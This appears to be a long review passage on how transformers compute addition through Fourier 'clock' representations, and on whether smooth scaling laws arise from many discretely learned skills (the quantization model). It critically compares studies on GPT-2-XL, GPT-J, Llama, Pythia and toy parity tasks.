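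## The algorithm learned for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues worked out in unusual detail how their one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Researchers who study arithmetic in language models have since compared their own findings with this algorithm.

### Addition as rotation

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. This is correct because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Circles suit modular addition because a full turn returns to the same point, so no extra step is needed to subtract 12.

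The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines two numbers with the angle-addition formulas,

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are about −0.87 and 0.5. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer by cos(α + β − γ), where γ is the angle of that answer. On the clock, 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

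The correct answer's lead of 0.13 over its neighbours is small, but a second circle can increase it. Suppose consecutive hours are 150° apart on the second circle. There, 1 and 3 score −0.87, so their totals over both circles are 0, while the correct answer, 2, totals 2 and no other hour totals more than 1. With 113 numbers, a single circle would always give some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn apart.

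Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the trained network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also examined the 512 neurons of the feedforward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. For 433 of these, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency closely matched the neuron's activity. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The least certain part of the account is how the network multiplies sines by cosines, a step they could not isolate.

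Other small networks learn variants. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes one that Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 and named the Pizza algorithm, in contrast to the Clock algorithm above. The network finds half the total angle and then doubles it. For 9 and 5, the halfway angle is 210°, which doubles to the same 420°. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a small network trained on a more complicated arithmetic task also learned a Fourier circuit, with one neuron almost exactly matching the theoretical formula. Fourier analysis breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

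### Measuring the circles during training

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the circular method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from the output. A network that has memorized its examples does not need those frequencies, so excluded loss stays low until the network begins to depend on them.

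For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. From then until about pass 9,400, training and test loss were flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was therefore switching to the circular method even on sums it had already memorized. Test loss fell suddenly only later, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed the memorized answers.

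This is some of the clearest evidence of hidden progress in any network. But both measures require knowing the finished network's frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues had no threshold for predicting when the test loss would fall.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this network as a main example of what it calls principled understanding. But the network has one layer and was trained on only one addition table. Whether a language model does anything similar is a separate question, which involves three claims. A language model might also represent numbers as points on circles. It might use the same algorithm, adding numbers by combining angles. And it might learn the algorithm the same way, with the circles forming gradually while the model still relies on memorized answers.

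### Circles in pretrained models

Circles could help a language model do ordinary addition because the last digit of a sum wraps around, even though the sum itself doesn't. Last digits add modulo 10: 15 + 93 ends in 8 because 5 + 3 = 8, and 7 + 6 ends in 3 because 13 wraps around to 3.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on sums of numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. For 15 + 93, some of its components favoured all numbers near 108, while others favoured all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. In Fourier terms, waves with long periods give the rough size of the answer, and waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 select the exact number.

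Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the slow waves or the fast waves (the fast ones have periods of roughly 10 or less) from different parts of the model and measured its accuracy.

| Component filtered | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feedforward layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The feedforward layers mostly estimate the rough size of the answer, and the attention layers do much of the exact computation. The errors after filtering fit this account. Without slow waves in the feedforward layers, answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but to have the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6. The feedforward layers also contribute to the exact computation, since filtering fast waves from both kinds of layer does far more damage than filtering them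 from attention alone.

When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, it reached only 94.4% accuracy. It had no high-frequency waves and was often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch. When it was given a pretrained model's number embeddings, which were kept fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Pretraining had evidently put something useful into the embeddings.

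Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in two models that were given four example sums in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create the mechanism. They also report that all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most of those from PaLM-2, were off by a multiple of 10. This is weaker evidence, since any method that handles the last digit separately could make such errors.

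Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models, without fine-tuning, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B scored 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the internal representation of each number a with nine functions: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the fitted shape a helix because it combines movement along a line with rotation. The cosine and sine of period 10 form a circle on which 37 is in the same place as 7 and 97, but the linear part and the circle of period 100 separate these numbers.

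One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix replaced the model's representation of the first number in a sum with the fitted helix for a different number. If the fit contains what the model uses, the answer should change to match the new number. Inserting the model's actual representation of the new number raised the score of the new answer by 8.3 units, the helix raised it by 7.2, and an equally large set of polynomial terms raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the fit does not work merely because it is flexible.

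In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the Clock algorithm. This is plausible, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza or from a table of memorized combinations. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama-3.1-8B, which they think may use additional methods.

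Their results also differ from those of Zhou and colleagues on which layers compute the sum. In GPT-J, attention mostly moves information and the feedforward layers add, whereas in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention does much of the exact calculation. So even if both models use circles, they seem to use them differently.

A circle may be useful because the model's representations are imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, with an R² of 0.997, and tried adding along it. For sums up to 100, this method was correct less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A small error along a line can change the last digit, whereas the ten digits are far apart on a circle of period 10.

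### How much a spike in the spectrum shows

Researchers often look for circles by checking the Fourier spectrum of a model's number embeddings for spikes at periods such as 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that these spikes are poor evidence of a usable representation. They found spikes in every language model they examined, in classical word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

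They compared the spikes with a stricter test, in which a simple classifier predicts a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text scored at chance, although its spike at period 10 was larger. A spike shows only that the average embedding differs between numbers with different last digits. If individual embeddings are scattered widely around those averages, the groups overlap and the classifier cannot recover the digit.

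This weakens arguments that rely on spectra alone. It matters less for the filtering and replacement experiments, because those changed the models' answers. The claim that a pretrained model represents numbers as circles is therefore fairly secure when someone has intervened on that model's circles, and much less secure when only its spectrum has been published.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to answer correctly for each operation.

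Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One neuron that matters for 226 − 68, for example, is active whenever the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when an operand is in a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of a set of answers, and the model answers 158 because that number is in many of these sets. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. It counted a match when the prompts that most activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with those the heuristic predicted.

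They then switched off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. When they switched off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt, accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number from unrelated heuristics.

In 2025, Anthropic reached a partly similar result by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its language models, adds 36 and 59. One path in the model approximates the sum while another determines the last digit, and together they give 95. The second path contains features that work like entries in a table. One responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Anthropic says the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it cannot rule out other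 paths.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers is a heuristic by Nikankin and colleagues' definition, but one would expect a neuron tuned to a wave of period 2 to behave the same way. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 helps determine the rough size of the answer, as the slow waves do. Anthropic's two paths correspond closely to the slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

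The remaining disagreement is about how the neurons combine. They may be separate rules that each raise the scores of their own set of answers, or they may implement rotation, in which case a group of neurons jointly produces the angle of the sum and no single neuron's output means much alone. Switching off the neurons for even numbers would reduce accuracy on sums with even numbers in either case, so the knockout experiments cannot distinguish the two. Both could also be true. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

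The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable. Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuits account for 96% of the 8-billion-parameter model's performance, but this figure measures whether they found the right components, not whether those components are heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for individual neurons in GPT-J preserve about 75% of the real neurons' performance. In their main intervention experiments, both groups used only prompts that the model answers correctly, so neither figure covers the sums that the models get wrong, which for GPT-J are a fifth of the total.

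All these experiments also use short numbers, mostly ones that fit into a single token. For longer sums, the model has to carry between tokens. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a recent account in which errors on ten-digit sums are often off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how the neurons combine. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" This is addition modulo 12, and the model represents the months on a circle. If the toy result carried over directly, the model would answer by rotating August six months around that circle.

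The model instead first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When they inserted the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. In the other direction, the state from a question about months made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in more than 60% of cases. The model also distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although both lead to September, so it had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12.

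Most of the addition takes place in 28 neurons of a single feedforward layer, 0.2% of that layer. Without them, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. With only these neurons left in the layer, accuracy was 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, every active neuron contributes a vector in a plane, and these vectors add up to one that points to the sum's angle on a circle with that group's period.

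Each of these neurons looks like a heuristic on its own. One, for example, is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. But together they represent the sum as a set of angles, which would not be expected of unrelated rules. This supports a version of the circular algorithm in Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence was weakest. Some uncertainty remains about whether the neurons do the multiplication that the angle-addition formulas require. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other, but in ordinary sums every neuron mixes both numbers in both signals. Feucht and colleagues also had to amplify the circular features tenfold to change the model's answers reliably, which suggests that other features matter too. They studied only this model and caution that others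 may work differently.

Llama-3.1-8B therefore only partly resembles the toy network. Both combine angles on several circles, but Llama's periods come from decimal notation, and it uses the circles to add without wrapping around. It could not do explicit modular arithmetic with a modulus of 7, 12 or 24, which is the toy task with a smaller modulus.

### Why a finished model says little about its history

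All the evidence on pretrained models so far comes from models at the end of training. It bears on the representation and algorithm they use, but not on how they learned them, because the same algorithm can develop in different ways. In the toy task, Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in networks trained on different amounts of data, even though networks with enough data did not grok. Someone who saw only the final weights could not tell whether a network had gone through a long period of memorization.

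Fu and colleagues describe two ways a model can learn usable circles, one of which is from ordinary text. When they swapped numbers between passages, so that they no longer matched the surrounding words, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. When they kept the words but allowed only one number in each stretch of text, it fell to 45. The model therefore learns about numbers both from the words around them and from other numbers nearby.

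Models can also learn circles in their embeddings without pretraining, if they are trained only on long sums. A model that writes its answer in blocks of three digits has to compute each block modulo 1,000, and the resulting embeddings gave near-perfect scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. When sums are short enough to fit in a single token, the model doesn't have to use modular arithmetic, and the result depended on the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the seed. One of these short-sum runs showed grokking, while another with the same optimizer never generalized. Zhou and colleagues used only short sums for the models they trained from scratch, which probably explains why they saw no fast waves in them.

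Evidence about how a mechanism developed during training has to come from checkpoints. Fu and colleagues tracked their transformer through pretraining on text, and both the spikes and the classifier scores rose smoothly. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons in the final set already accounted for an average of 79% of what the heuristics contributed. Switching off the neurons relevant to a sum destroyed accuracy at every checkpoint, so there was no sign of a separate memorized solution that later disappeared.

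These results are evidence against the toy history, but neither rules it out. Fu and colleagues measured the embeddings, not the ability to add, and a representation can form smoothly before the model learns to use it. Nikankin and colleagues began at step 23,000 because it was the first checkpoint they examined with good arithmetic. Their data therefore leave out the period when the model learned to add, which could have included a phase of memorization or a sudden improvement. Researchers could fit the helix at Pythia's earlier checkpoints and test when it begins to affect the model's answers, the nearest equivalent of restricted and excluded loss. Injection experiments offer a more controlled comparison, and *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) already looks for Fourier features in language models trained with modular addition in their data.

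## Smooth loss curves as sums of many discrete skills

As language models grow, their average loss usually falls along a smooth curve close to a power law, so each doubling in size cuts the loss by about the same fraction. Yet some of the skills that reduce this loss appear suddenly, as Baherwani and colleagues found with copying. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues reconciles these observations by treating the smooth curve as the sum of a very large number of small jumps.

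### From skill frequencies to a power law

The hypothesis has three parts. First, what a model must learn divides into separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and at any moment a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Second, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first, so a larger model also learns less useful ones. Third, the frequencies with which the quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law.

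Let pₖ be the probability that a prediction needs the k-th most common quantum, with pₖ proportional to k^−(α+1). Suppose that every prediction needs exactly one quantum and costs b bits if the model lacks it and a bits if the model has it. After the model has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

Lₙ = a + (b − a) Σ pₖ, summed over all k > n.

The sum is the share of predictions whose quantum is still missing. For large n it is close to the integral of the power law from n to infinity, which is proportional to n^−α. Therefore

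Lₙ − a ∝ n^−α.

If α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, the most common quantum is needed for 61% of predictions, and the next three for 15%, 7% and 4%. Learning these four in order lowers the loss from 1 bit to 0.39, 0.24, 0.17 and then 0.13. The loss roughly halves each time n doubles, from 0.13 after 4 quanta to 0.07 after 8 and 0.04 after 16. The model learns each quantum in a single jump, but the curve looks smooth because the drops soon become too small to notice on a graph. The eighth quantum removes only 0.01 bits, and the sixteenth 0.002.

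Nobody can count a language model's quanta directly, so Michaud and colleagues related n to quantities they could measure. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss falls as a power of model size, with exponent α. For training time, they assumed that a quantum half as common takes twice as long to learn. In the example, the k-th quantum then takes k² times as long as the first, so the model must train four times as long to halve its loss. In general, the exponent for training time is α/(α + 1). The exponent for the amount of data is the same if the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum.

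### Five hundred parity problems

Multitask sparse parity satisfies these assumptions by design. In the version with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, Michaud and colleagues gave each subtask three hidden positions among 100 task bits. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps, with 20,000 fresh examples at each step. In a separate experiment, they trained with repeated passes over a fixed set of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

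The average loss fell roughly as a power law in network size, training time and data. Loss on individual subtasks dropped abruptly at different times, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least. Larger networks and networks trained on more data reached a lower average loss because they learned more subtasks. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

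So discrete learning can produce a smooth power law in a real network, but the measured exponents did not closely match the predicted ones. For training time, the theory gives 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, and Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. This is partly because a subtask half as common took only about 1.75 times as long to learn, which by itself would raise the exponent to about 0.35. The finite list of subtasks probably contributes too. The derivation assumes an endless supply of rarer quanta, whereas a network that has learned the 100 most common of 500 subtasks has only about half as much left to learn as the formula implies. But a finite list can't explain every discrepancy, because it should make all the curves steeper, and for small values of α the exponent for network size was lower than predicted.

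### Predicting the next skill from the first

The quantization model does not describe what happens inside the network during a jump. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, filled this gap with a model simple enough to solve. The strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which stand for two layers of a network. While both are small, increasing either one has little effect, but as they grow, each speeds up the growth of the other. Under gradient descent, the strength R of a skill at time t is

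R(t) = S / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) e^(−rt)),

where R₀ is its starting strength, S is its strength when fully learned, and the rate r is proportional to the skill's frequency. This is an S-shaped curve, and each skill follows its own without affecting the others.

The formula also shows that a skill can look discrete even though it changes continuously. A skill that starts at a thousandth of its full strength reaches half strength after 6.9 units of time (a unit being 1/r) and takes 4.4 units to climb from 10% to 90%. A skill that starts at a millionth reaches half strength after 13.8 units, but the climb still takes 4.4. The climb looks like a jump when it is short compared with the time before it, and that depends on how weak the skill was at the start.

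A real network must also discover which bits matter, which the solvable model has built in. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single parity problem and found that the solvable model matched its learning curve if the model's learning was slowed by a factor of 22. They then used the same factor to predict how a network would learn five problems with frequencies proportional to k^−1.6. By the formula, the second skill should take three times as long as the first, and the fifth thirteen times as long. The network's skills began to rise at about the predicted times. On the single problem, a skill needed about 800 examples and about four hidden neurons, and these numbers also held for all five problems. In a transformer, the times at which five skills emerged followed the same power law in their frequency rank.

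Nam and colleagues did not fit the model to the later skills, so these are real predictions. The agreement was looser toward the end of each curve, where the network took longer than the model to finish learning a skill because several neurons contribute to it and finish at different times. The results for network size also varied a lot between runs, because some networks used their neurons for rare skills before common ones. The task also suits a model in which skills do not interact, because its five skills never occur in the same example.

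### Skills that wait their turn

How long a rare skill takes to learn also depends on the optimizer. Nam and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent, in which a skill's influence on each weight is proportional to its frequency. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam, as Michaud and colleagues did. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, they trained a network on two parity problems, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer problem took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began to improve rapidly on it only after finishing the common one. They called this the Domino effect because skills seemed to fall one after another.

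Their explanation is easiest to follow with a simplified version of Adam that changes every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Suppose that for some weight the common skill contributes +0.9 to the gradient and the rare skill −0.1. The sum is positive, so the weight moves in the direction that helps the common skill, and the rare skill has no effect on the step. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's contribution is close to zero, so the sum is about −0.1 and the weight takes a full-sized step for the rare skill. Under plain gradient descent, this step would be only a ninth as large as the earlier step for the common skill alone, and Adam's behavior falls between the two.

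In the extreme case, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino model, skills are learned one after another and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned is then proportional to time, and the exponent for time equals α instead of α/(α + 1). The two models make the same prediction about network size but different predictions about time, so measured exponents might distinguish them. The table gives the time exponent that each model predicts from the size exponent, or from α itself for parity. Chinchilla is DeepMind's 2022 study of how loss depends on model size and data.

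| | α or size exponent | Time exponent, quantization model | Time exponent, Domino model | Time or data exponent, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask parity (Michaud and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, later refit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Neither model predicts well in every case. Both predict slower improvement than was observed on parity and faster improvement than was observed on Pythia. For Chinchilla, the better model depends on whose fit of the curve is used. Liu and colleagues also repeated the multitask parity experiment with four settings of Adam and several values of α. The exponents changed with the settings, and no setting gave the values that either model predicts. With the settings that gave the best learning, the exponents for both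 time and size tended to lie between α/(α + 1) and α. This disagrees with the 0.45 that Michaud and colleagues measured, perhaps because the slope depends on which part of the curve is fitted.

These failures matter for whether the law's quantitative predictions transfer to language models. A law that is only roughly right for a dataset built to satisfy it can't be tested precisely on natural text, where nobody knows α independently. Neither an approximate match nor a moderate mismatch in a language model would be strong evidence about the law. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the Domino model fully describes how language models scale. In a more detailed model, where skills compete for limited capacity, they obtained a size exponent of 0.34 from skills whose frequencies fall as 1/k. Both simpler models predict no improvement with size for those frequencies.

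### Single tokens in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues broke down the loss of seven Pythia models by token to see whether language models learn in the same way. They estimated the size exponent, 0.083, from the six smaller models, leaving out the largest because it did not fit the line.

In multitask parity, the losses on individual examples cluster around two values, near zero for solved subtasks and near one bit for unsolved ones. Pythia's losses had a high peak near zero but no second peak. This counts against the simplest version of the model, in which every missing quantum raises the loss by the same amount. It is weaker evidence against discreteness itself, because missing skills may raise the loss by very different amounts. Without the relevant skill, a language model's loss might be four bits on a common word and fifteen on a rare name, which would spread a second peak too widely to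 be visible.

Predictions of some tokens improve at only one model size, but most improve at several. Michaud and colleagues describe this difference with two terms from genetics. A token is monogenic if its prediction depends on a single quantum, as some traits depend on a single gene, and polygenic if several quanta each improve the prediction. On this account, most tokens are polygenic, although the derivation of the power law assumed that all of them are monogenic.

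Even the sharp curves are uncertain, because each model size was trained only once. A token's loss might be high in one model and low in the next larger model by chance. Michaud and colleagues suggest repeating the runs to see whether the average loss over seeds falls smoothly, but that average could mislead, because it will also be smooth if each run learns the skill suddenly at a partly random time. The spread of losses across seeds would be more useful. If a skill is discrete, runs of the same size should fall into two groups, as they did in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues. If the losses instead form one group that moves down gradually as models grow, the skill is not discrete at that level. The ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes allow a small version of this test.

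### Sorting tokens by their gradients

The third part of the hypothesis concerns how often predicting text requires each quantum. To estimate this, Michaud and colleagues tried to list a language model's quanta using its gradients. The gradient of the loss on a token describes how each weight should change to improve that prediction. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions.

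They applied the method to the smallest Pythia model and chose 10,000 tokens that it predicted with a probability above 90%. They left out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the passage, because these are very common. They then measured the angle between every pair of gradients and used a standard algorithm to sort the tokens into clusters, 400 in the version they examined most closely. Many clusters made sense. The tokens in one cluster shared a rule, since each was the next number in a numerical sequence. In most clusters, however, the model was predicting the same token each time, usually for a recognizable reason.

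If each cluster is a quantum, its size indicates how often predicting text requires that quantum. A size exponent of 0.083 implies cluster size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, combining results for different numbers of clusters. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and describe the agreement as very rough.

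This result deserves little weight for several reasons. On multitask parity, where the true slope is −1.4, the method returned about −1.1, and nobody knows whether it has a similar bias in Pythia. The clusters are also small. If 10,000 tokens belonged to a thousand quanta with the predicted frequencies, the hundredth most common quantum would have about a dozen tokens and the thousandth only one. The predicted slope is also uncertain. The theory concerns the loss above the floor a, and the Chinchilla fit, which subtracts such a floor, has an exponent of 0.34. That would imply a slope of −1.34, which is also within the measurement error. Finally, word frequencies also fall with a slope near −1. Since most clusters predict a single token, their sizes might reflect word frequencies whether or not the model learns in discrete units.

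### What would count against discreteness

A smooth loss curve doesn't show whether a model learns discrete skills, because the sum of many small, sudden drops can approximate any smooth decline. Theories without discrete skills also predict power laws. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) presents a single theory that covers both discrete subtasks and the gradual approximation of a continuous function. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two measured properties of text, one of which is how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. The prediction matched the loss curves of trained models, especially those with long contexts. It did not require identifying any skills, whereas researchers using the quantization model have so far had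 to infer its α from the loss curve it is meant to explain.

The idea of polygenic tokens makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a sharp curve is taken as evidence of one quantum and a gradual curve as evidence of many, then no curve for a single token can contradict it. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories presuppose the hypothesis, and they call the assumption that everything models learn is discrete probably their riskiest. They write that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that most tokens depend on many hidden quanta. They also had to assume that quanta are independent, when some may depend on others, and that a larger network can hold more quanta but does not learn any faster, which is false in practice. Liu and colleagues, whose 2026 study compared the emergence of 91 tasks, add that researchers can find quanta only after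 training, and that these often do not correspond to interpretable skills.

The hypothesis becomes testable if it requires different tokens to share quanta. When a model learns a quantum, the loss should fall at the same time on every token that uses it. A limited number of these times would then have to explain the loss curves of millions of tokens, including tokens that were not used to identify the times. If each new token needed drops at its own times, the quanta would only redescribe the curves.

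*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) shows what a shared quantum looks like in a toy task. Each of the task's 32 problems combines a private parity with one that all the problems share. The answer is 0 if both parities are 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned neither parity can do no better than give the answer 1 a probability of three quarters, which leaves an average loss of 0.81 bits. Once it has learned one parity, the answer is certain when that parity is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that parity is 1, so the average loss is exactly half a bit. On the problem the paper highlights, the loss paused near half a bit when the network had learned the private parity, and collapsed when the network learned the shared one.

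This is convincing because the loss pauses at half a bit, where gradual learning gives no reason to expect a pause. The same paper repeats the earlier demonstration with 64 separate parity problems, and the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical problem. For natural text, the loss at which such a pause should occur is much harder to calculate, because nobody knows which skills a token needs. Kangaslahti and colleagues' POLCA method tries to separate the contributions of several skills to one token, but it can itself create sudden changes, so it can't show whether the skills are discrete. Minniti and colleagues recovered candidate quanta from a transformer that turns numerals into English number names, but they did not test a language model pretrained on ordinary text.

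### A million token curves

The largest test so far is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and recorded its loss on individual validation tokens throughout. They described each token's curve by a single S-shaped fall,

ℓ(t) = ℓ_end + Δ / (1 + e^(λ(t − τ))),

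where τ is the midpoint of the fall, Δ its size and λ its sharpness. They call τ the token's learning time.

The average of the fitted curves closely followed the real validation loss. When Wang and colleagues replaced each token's drop in loss with one average shape, shifted to that token's learning time, they could still reproduce how fast the total loss fell. The number of tokens with a given learning time declined roughly as a power law. They found the same pattern when they varied the amount of training data (50 runs of a smaller model on 1 to 35 billion tokens) and the model size (60 runs of models from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters). They conclude that the smooth power law comes mainly from when tokens are learned, and only slightly from the shape of each token's curve.

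The study's evidence about timing is good. In repeated runs, the loss on its example tokens fell at similar points, which suggests that the timing depends more on the token than on chance. The study also tested the role of the data with an artificial arithmetic task in which the frequency of short and long expressions could be set. When all ten lengths were equally common, the total loss fell almost in a straight line and did not follow a power law. In that task at least, the mix of difficulties shapes the curve, much as the third part of the quanta hypothesis would suggest.

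The evidence that tokens are learned in steps is weaker than the title implies. An adjustable parameter, λ, sets the width of an S-curve, and the fall from 90% to 10% of its height takes 4.4/λ. With a small enough λ, the curve is nearly a straight line across the whole run, so a good fit does not by itself show a sudden change. The similarity of the average shapes is also less surprising than it looks, because Wang and colleagues seem, from their formulas, to have calculated these shapes from the fitted curves, which can differ only in position, height and width. The fifty raw curves they print show fairly localized falls, but they selected those tokens for having a clear signal. They present the S-curve as a convenient way to locate the main fall in a noisy curve and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

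Their account also differs from that of Michaud and colleagues on tokens that need several skills. Wang and colleagues suppose that such a token becomes easy only when the model has learned the last of the regularities it depends on, so its loss would drop once. In the quantization model, each quantum lowers the loss separately, so the loss drops several times. Fitting one S-curve per token cannot distinguish the two accounts, because a wide curve also fits a series of separate drops reasonably well.

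Wang and colleagues then used the learning times to change the training data. From step 2,000 onward, they increased the share of passages in which many tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. This shows that learning times help identify which data is useful at a given stage. But a token that improves gradually also has a period when it improves fastest, so we would expect this benefit with or without discrete skills.

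Other researchers already use the quantization model as a premise. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more expressive architecture should make better use of its training data, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a joint law for model size and the amount of distinct text. These papers show that the model is useful for deriving further results, but a formula that fits the total loss doesn't establish that the loss is a sum of discrete skills, since other processes could produce the same total.

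Wang and colleagues have released the loss curves of a million tokens, which makes a fairer comparison between steps and gradual change possible. One could fit each curve at half of the checkpoints with a single step, with several steps, and with a gradual decline that has equally many parameters, then compare how well each fit predicts the other half. Requiring different tokens to share the times of their steps would make this a test of quanta in particular. If the shared steps predicted no better than a separate gradual decline for each token, the claim that most tokens are polygenic would be hard to defend.

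## Rare skills and model size

In the quantization model, a larger network learns rarer skills because it has room for more of them. This assumption does not explain why a small network could not learn a rare skill given enough examples. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They derive an answer for a toy task, then test it by mixing artificial tasks into the pretraining text of language models with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters.

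They start from the usual formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens,

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

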